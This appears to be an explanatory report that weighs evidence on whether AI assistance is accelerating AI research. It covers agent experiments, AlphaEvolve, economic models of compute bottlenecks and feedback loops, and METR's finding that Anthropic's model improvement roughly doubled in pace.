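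In another test, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

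This looks much better than the results of Kirgis and colleagues, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the agents could always measure their progress. The agents that wrote the rejected papers had no such score. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products.

The last test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during a session with Claude, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude compared their answers with the researcher's choice and rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

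These were moments when the human was already known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful as a second opinion when a project is going wrong, but it would often make things worse if it overruled researchers who were on the right track.

### AlphaEvolve and the loop through hardware

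AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, can directly improve how efficiently Google uses compute. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. This approach suits problems with a clear score, which are common in Google's data centres.

Google reported three results from its own operations. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by about 1%. It also proposed a change to a circuit in a future TPU.

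Making a kernel 23% faster cuts total training time by only 1% if the kernel took up about 5% of that time. The faster kernel takes 1 / 1.23 = 81% of its former time, a saving of 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have cut the total by only about 5%. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI progress. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that part ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If it makes the part a hundred times cheaper, the total is still $50.5 million. Progress would look very fast at first and then almost stop, unless AI could also improve the other part.

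Some parts also have a natural limit. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which can take expensive training runs to test.

A 1% saving is also small compared with the growth of compute. A laboratory whose compute quadruples every year, as the leading laboratories' did in 2025, gains 1% in less than three days. But software savings are easy to apply once found, and a hundred separate improvements of 1% would compound to make training 2.7 times as efficient. The speedrun results suggest that agents don't yet find improvements that steadily in programs people have already worked on for a long time.

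The circuit change is the most unusual of the three results because it completes a loop. TPUs train Gemini, Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, and one of those changes goes into a later TPU. The loop is slow because a new circuit has to wait for the next generation of chips, while Google can install a faster kernel as soon as it passes the tests. Engineers also have to verify each circuit change before production, since circuits in finished chips are hard to repair.

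All three results come from Google. An outsider with the right chips could time a published kernel, but would need Google's records to check the 0.7% figure or learn how much the circuit change improved the TPU.

### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Amdahl's law also applies to people's work. Suppose a research cycle at Larkfield takes ten days: one to find an idea, four to write the code, three to run the experiment, one to read the results and one to decide what to do next. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the four days become half a day and the cycle takes 6.5 days, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

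Suppose a ten-day research cycle consists of seven days of human work and a three-day experiment. If AI makes all the human work four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own, that work takes 1.75 days. The experiment still takes three days because it depends on the chips, so the whole cycle takes 4.75 days and research is 2.1 times as fast. The experiment's share of the cycle rises from 30% to 63%.

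Larkfield's researchers could work on other projects while they wait, which might speed up research more than this example suggests. But those projects need experiments too, and if the laboratory's chips are already in constant use, the extra experiments have to be smaller or join a queue. Better agents could help by catching mistakes before a run starts or by choosing more informative experiments.

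Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the effect. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on each input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stays constant and AI makes each researcher four times as productive, total research effort rises by a factor of 4 to the power ⅓, or about 1.6. If AI instead multiplies productivity by 1.4 to 2, which is METR's range, the factor is only 1.1 to 1.3. Salaries are probably a smaller share now that spending on compute has grown so much, which would make the gain even smaller.

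Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Some of the extra work is useful but doesn't speed up research much. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it.

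Anthropic's main reply to these objections is that brilliant ideas are rare in AI research and most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that can do this work matter a lot even if their judgement never improves, because each person can direct many more experiments. But the experiments still need chips, and Anthropic itself says such work now "costs almost nothing in human time, even if it still has costs in compute".

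## Whether automated research can speed up without more compute

Claude already helps Anthropic build the next Claude. If each model helped enough with the next one, AI progress could keep speeding up even if the company never hired another researcher or bought another chip. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. The obstacle is that each improvement tends to take more research to find than the last.

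### More researchers, harder problems

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a laboratory whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and progress keeps speeding up.

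Software progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. They cite Epoch AI's central estimates of r, which are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess.

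Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

In this example AI does all the research. People still do much of it today, so it also matters how much extra research a better model makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with three links:

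1. More research effort leads to better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of each link is an elasticity. The first elasticity is the returns to research, r. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

If a laboratory raises its research effort by 10% and the product is 0.5, the better models that result add about another 5%, the next ones 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain levels off at about 20%. If the product were 1.2, the successive gains would grow, from 10% to 12% to 14.4% and so on.

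In the special case of the imaginary laboratory, doubling the efficiency of its software doubles its number of researchers, so the second and third links multiply to exactly 1 and the result depends only on r.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three links from published figures. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency (A) and the inputs to research have each grown about threefold a year.

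For the second link, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying A by e does the same. The product of the three links is therefore 1 × 6.5 × the third link, which exceeds 1 if the third link is greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

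Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). The product of the links is then about 0.56, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

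Even 9% is probably too high, because the staff were estimating only their own output. If salaries are a third of research costs, total research effort rises by about 3% per ECI point.

The third link is the weakest part of the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. They suggest estimating it instead by multiplying the value of a better model, compared with more copies of the old one, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No laboratory publishes that share, but older research implies that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies. At 35%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, while at 16% even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

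The returns to research are also uncertain. Estimates of the growth in A go well above threefold a year, and faster growth lowers the threshold, as long as research inputs still triple:

| Growth of A per year | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

At sixfold growth, a gain of 9% per point almost reaches the threshold, and at tenfold growth it is well above it. A gain of 3% per point falls short in every row. But research inputs may now also be growing faster than threefold. Counting the recent surge in OpenAI's inference for internal coding, for example, would raise the threshold again.

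An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI had doubled research productivity by the twelfth point and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the latest rate would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the link has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Ten times the researchers with the same chips

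This calibration combines people, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. If AI adds a lot of labour but the laboratory has no more chips for experiments, the result depends on how well labour can replace them. Economists often describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

R is research effort, K is experimental compute, and L is labour, including the work of AI. All three start at 1. If σ is 0, R is the smaller of K and L, so extra labour does not raise R without extra compute. If σ is 1, R = √(K × L).

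Suppose labour rises tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The table gives the results for other values:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

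Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Small differences in σ matter little at first but a great deal as labour grows. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 2.4-fold if σ is 0.71 and 2.8-fold if it is 0.83, but the ceilings are 5.7-fold and 32-fold.

The equal weights are also an assumption. If labour had a weight of a third, in line with the salary share above, ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 2.2 instead of 3.2 when σ is 1.

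### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, research compute and the price of renting chips.

Their method assumes that companies try to keep costs down. When compute gets cheaper compared with staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy a lot more compute per employee. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per employee should rise fourfold when σ is 2 and stay the same when σ is 0.

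In the first model, K is the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper compared with staff, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies behave this way when compute can replace labour, and the model gives a σ of 2.58. Ten times the labour would then multiply research effort by about 4.6.

The second model counts experiments instead, on the assumption that useful ones must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of each experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they couldn't easily do without them. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra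 labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI. But Epoch AI estimates that in the same year, 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for other research as on compute for final training runs.

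Getting the ratio of research compute to training compute wrong matters little if the ratio really is constant. But a constant ratio causes a more serious problem for the second model, where this ratio is the number of large experiments a laboratory can run. The number then never varies, so the data include no laboratory that could run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the model's estimate "could be badly wrong".

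The first model's estimate of σ is not very stable. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which is too close to 1 for the data to show whether there is a ceiling.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the most detailed reply to the bottleneck argument. It responds to Epoch AI, which used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that progress in software alone would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply that progress could reach a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times its present speed.

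Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. The figures typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a small survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

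Abundant AI researchers could also find ways to get each result with less compute. Forethought's suggestions include testing ideas at a smaller scale, designing better experiments and stopping failed runs early. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, a fixed advantage like this raises research output once and leaves σ unchanged. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller runs. That will be hard if ideas that look promising in small trials keep doing worse than expected at full scale.

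Better planning can help more when results are more predictable. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares the search for new ideas to exploring a landscape. If the height of every point is random, even a brilliant researcher can only test points one after another, and AI doesn't help. If nearby points have similar heights, or the terrain has some other structure, a good researcher can use a few tests to predict where the peaks are. AI research seems to have some structure, since laboratories can often predict how a model will improve with scale. Nobody has measured how much structure it has.

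Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose Larkfield, the invented laboratory, has enough chips for 100 trial runs of a certain quality. If algorithmic efficiency triples, it can do 300 runs on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expect savings like these to help progress continue when the number of chips is fixed. But if Larkfield uses the same improvement to train a better flagship model, and needs its trials to keep up with it, it can still do only 100.

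Forethought objects that laboratories have already coped with a shortage of large experiments. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which σ is 0 and only large experiments count. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew enormously over the decade.

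Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not hold back an acceleration in its early stages. The formula only partly supports this. With ten times the labour, research effort is 2.8 at a σ of 0.83 and 3.2 at a σ of 1, so the value of σ hardly matters. With a thousand times the labour, research effort is about 10 at a σ of 0.83 and 32 at a σ of 1.

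Forethought tentatively puts the chance at 10–40% that software improvements would increase effective compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without any new hardware. Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, consider a smaller change. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software-driven acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are informed guesses about a time when AI can do all AI research.

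### Picking the low apples

All these formulas treat a hundred AI researchers as a hundred times as much labour as one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, think this is wrong for today's agents. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a cheap robot that picks quickly but can only reach the lower branches, so a second robot of the same height picks the same apples.

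In their model, agents can reach a share λ of the apples. People and agents find the apples within their reach at rates r_H and r_A for each dollar, and a laboratory spends x_H on people and x_A on agents. The share of apples still on the tree is:

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first part covers the low apples, which agents and people can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them four times as fast per dollar as people do. Agents are better value at first. Once they have picked half the apples within their reach, or 20% of the total, the laboratory gets as many apples by spending its next dollar on people, and after that people are better value.

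Each new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress and then runs into diminishing returns. Once people take over again, they make progress at the same proportional rate as before. In practice, progress could still look smooth, because companies release new models often and people use AI to speed up their own work.

Cunningham and Shetty find some support for this in the NanoGPT speedrun. One human contribution, the Muon optimiser, cut training time by 21% and was later used to train much larger models. Two contributions from AI agents cut it by 1.2% and 0.9%. In a separate project, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

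Some results fit the model less well. In January 2026, an AI system called TTT-Discover produced a kernel more than 15% faster than the best human version, although it used a strategy similar to one the best human engineers were already using. The examples also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the model predicts that later agents will reach a higher level of performance.

Self-improvement can still take off in this model if enough undiscovered improvements are just out of the agents' reach. Each generation of agents would have to find improvements that raise the next generation's reach by more than its own had risen. If reach is measured by METR's time horizon, each doubling would have to lead to more than one further doubling. Nobody knows how the undiscovered improvements are distributed, so the model is useful for identifying what to look for but not for predicting the outcome. It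 also leaves out agents' need for compute to run experiments, which would make acceleration harder.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field of research: the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar division to examine whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people.

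In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for some tasks, but progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

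Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which has to be above 1. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives a return for efficiency of 1.07, which is barely enough.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute, he gets a return for capability of 3.45, well above the threshold.

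To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to represent the published evidence, and he warns that the data can't support a precise probability, so it isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The outcome also depends most on efficiency growth. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

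These results are consistent with the estimate that the loop is too weak in 2026, because it could still become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much research today's AI adds, while Tadepalli works out where recent trends would lead if they continued until AI did nearly all research tasks.

However, Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of experimental or training compute would stop the acceleration. If AI needs many more experiments as it takes over research, the model overestimates the acceleration.

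The model may be too pessimistic in other ways. It assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as just a more efficient worker, though such an AI might find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would. The measurements come from different periods. For example, the growth in staff is measured mostly since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025.

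### The slower loop through revenue

Better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. This loop depends on more compute, so it isn't evidence that compute has stopped mattering, but it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues base their version of the loop on an April 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek about how feedback loops combine.

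Several loops running together can have a combined strength above 1 even if each is too weak alone. Revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, which improve models directly, and for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the strength of these extra loops, but their formula allows a rough calculation. The software loop had a strength of about 0.56, so the others have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Training compute alone would add enough if each ECI point increased the money available for chips by about 7%, because 0.07 × 6.5 is a little over 0.44. A 16-point gain would then roughly triple that money.

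That is not an extreme requirement. Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times as high as a year earlier. But better models don't account for all of that growth. Laboratories still pay for much of their compute with money from investors, who are betting on future revenue. The calculation also relies on the generous fourfold estimate of AI's contribution to research.

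The formula assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up their price. That may be reasonable for one small company, but in 2026 the leading laboratories were competing for scarce chips and rental prices were rising. Some of their extra revenue therefore went on higher prices, and some bought chips that a competitor would otherwise have used. For the industry as a whole, the loop can only run as fast as companies build fabs and data centres, which takes years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software feedback loop as only one of three.

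Progress accelerates only if training compute or algorithmic efficiency starts to grow faster. If a laboratory's effective compute grows twelvefold every year, that growth is very fast, but its rate is constant.

The same loop could work across the whole economy if AI raised output and the extra output paid for more chips. There is little sign of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

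### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities.

They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Programs can quickly check whether code runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI can practise such tasks many times without human help. It is much harder to check whether a business plan was wise or a patient received the best care. Improving at that kind of work may require data that companies can collect only slowly, however good their algorithms are.

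Agents are also likely to help with some parts of AI research more than others, so progress might speed up only temporarily. During that time, scores on benchmarks made up mostly of coding and mathematics could rise sharply even if most users noticed little change.

A narrow acceleration would also raise less money for chips. It would bring in some revenue, because customers already spend heavily on coding tools, but a model that improved only at optimising its own training would earn little from other customers. The laboratory would have to rely mostly on the chips it could already afford, so a shortage of experiments would matter more.

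A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that discovers how models can learn from very few examples during use. Models that learn this way might need much less data to become good at medicine or business, even if the research was meant only to raise a benchmark score.

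## Whether capability gains have sped up, and what slower growth of compute would do

If AI assistance speeds up research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. The best models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but AI was hardly helping with research then. Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster still since October 2025, and AI assistance is a much more plausible cause of this speed-up than of the earlier one.

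### The speedup of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its scores for pre-2023 models are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores for individual models to check whether the pace has changed again since then.

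| Models | Period | ECI at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 126.2 to 137.6 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning: o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| Reasoning: GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

Reasoning models improved at nearly the same pace in both periods. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put the trend at 14 points a year, so publicly released models show no sign of a second speedup.

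A recent speedup would be hard to detect, though. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year for three months, the best score would have risen by an extra 3.5 points, about the margin of error on that model's score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they first appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

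The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speedup. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't trained their models for these conditions. The analysis also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed a speedup consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. Progress on work that is harder to mark may not have sped up as much.

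### Longer tasks and shakier readings

METR's time horizon has also been growing faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists the 50% time horizon of leading models as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Based on the models' release dates, the horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1 and every four months between o1 and GPT-5.2. The long-run average since 2019 is about seven months. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the current rate is tenfold a year, or a doubling about every four months.

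These readings have become less reliable as models have improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Whether Opus 4.5 was a big advance therefore depends on which success rate is used. The upper end of the estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Anthropic reports that METR placed the later Mythos Preview at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Once a model can do nearly all of the longest tasks, the test can't measure how much better its successor is.

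A reply to *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth was temporary. At 80% success, its author sees little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as laboratories expanded reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier pace after o3. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so laboratories could expand it quickly. Now that it uses a lot, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. If that is right, the speedup came partly from using compute in a new way, and laboratories would have to find another new way to use it to repeat the speedup.

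### A second speedup at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent change comes from the METR assessment that Anthropic commissioned. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

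Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the true figure could be lower because the index is made up of tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speedup of 1.7 without the newest of these data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the data from public models alone could mean that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace never changed, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

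A rough check using Epoch AI's public scores suggests that Anthropic's models have improved faster since September 2025. Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The next big release, Claude Opus 5 in July, scored slightly lower than Fable 5, and extending the second period to include it reduces the ratio to 1.5.

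Anthropic seems to have sped up, even though the record across all companies kept rising at the same rate. This is partly because Anthropic was catching up. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, while Fable 5 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's best model. Without those three points, Anthropic improved about 1.4 times as fast as before. Catching up can't explain progress beyond what competitors have achieved, but outsiders can't tell whether the unreleased models are ahead of competitors' models.

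The public record fits the view of the writer Ramez Naam, who saw no sign of accelerating progress in September 2026, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* His data couldn't include what METR saw two months later. Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* also calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. METR's finding doesn't contradict that, because a laboratory can work twice as fast with AI's help without each gain producing a bigger one. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, the loop would still have to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself.

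Anthropic has moved towards METR's position during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. METR said Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey and overlooked the chance that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. By September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its report on Claude Opus 5.5.

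After METR published its findings on 5 November, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, in the same statement, which was carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

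### Why a faster trend doesn't reveal its cause

The pace of progress doubled in 2024, but AI assistance was probably not an important cause. Claude Code didn't come out until February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Within a few months in 2024, laboratories began using more reinforcement learning, using more compute for each answer and training models to reason in text before answering. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. A speedup alone is therefore weak evidence that AI assistance caused it.

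Something similar may have happened in early 2026. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the people who developed Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic kept the details secret. The article suggests that Anthropic also trained Mythos with more compute, and quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the company had expanded or improved pre-training.

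METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and was responsible for most of the speedup by October 2026. Both accounts could be true if human researchers made the breakthrough behind Mythos and AI then kept progress going at the faster pace. But METR's figure of 80% for AI's share is a guess. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

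A small change in that share makes a large difference to how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, Anthropic would have been improving 1.18 times as fast as before without it. If AI caused half, the figure would be 1.45, which means other changes would have produced a substantial speedup.

Compute is one of those other changes. METR says it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but the compute Anthropic uses for experiments or for running Claude as a research assistant may have. The company's total compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, and Tadepalli's objection to METR's figure is based on growth in research compute.

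A convincing test would vary the amount of AI assistance while keeping compute the same. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others last year's, give every team the same number of chips, and compare their progress after several months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which teams get random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, with AI replacing some of the human labour to reduce the cost. The comparison should include work that is hard to mark automatically, because the benefit of AI is most in doubt there.

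Outsiders trying to explain past progress would benefit most from knowing the training compute of each model released since 2024 and how much laboratories spend each year on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures.

### How much of the yearly gain comes from compute

Even without that information, we can estimate roughly how faster or slower growth in compute would affect capability gains. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each factor of e in effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 6.5 × ln 5 = 10.5 points a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it adds another 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points. The total is 17.6 points a year, of which compute again contributes 59%.

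The table shows the same calculation for slower growth in compute and for the two higher estimates of efficiency growth, from Ho and colleagues and from Epoch AI. The results are rough calculations, not published forecasts.

| Growth in training compute per year | Efficiency 3× | Efficiency 6× | Efficiency 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 17.6 points | 22.1 points | 25.4 points |
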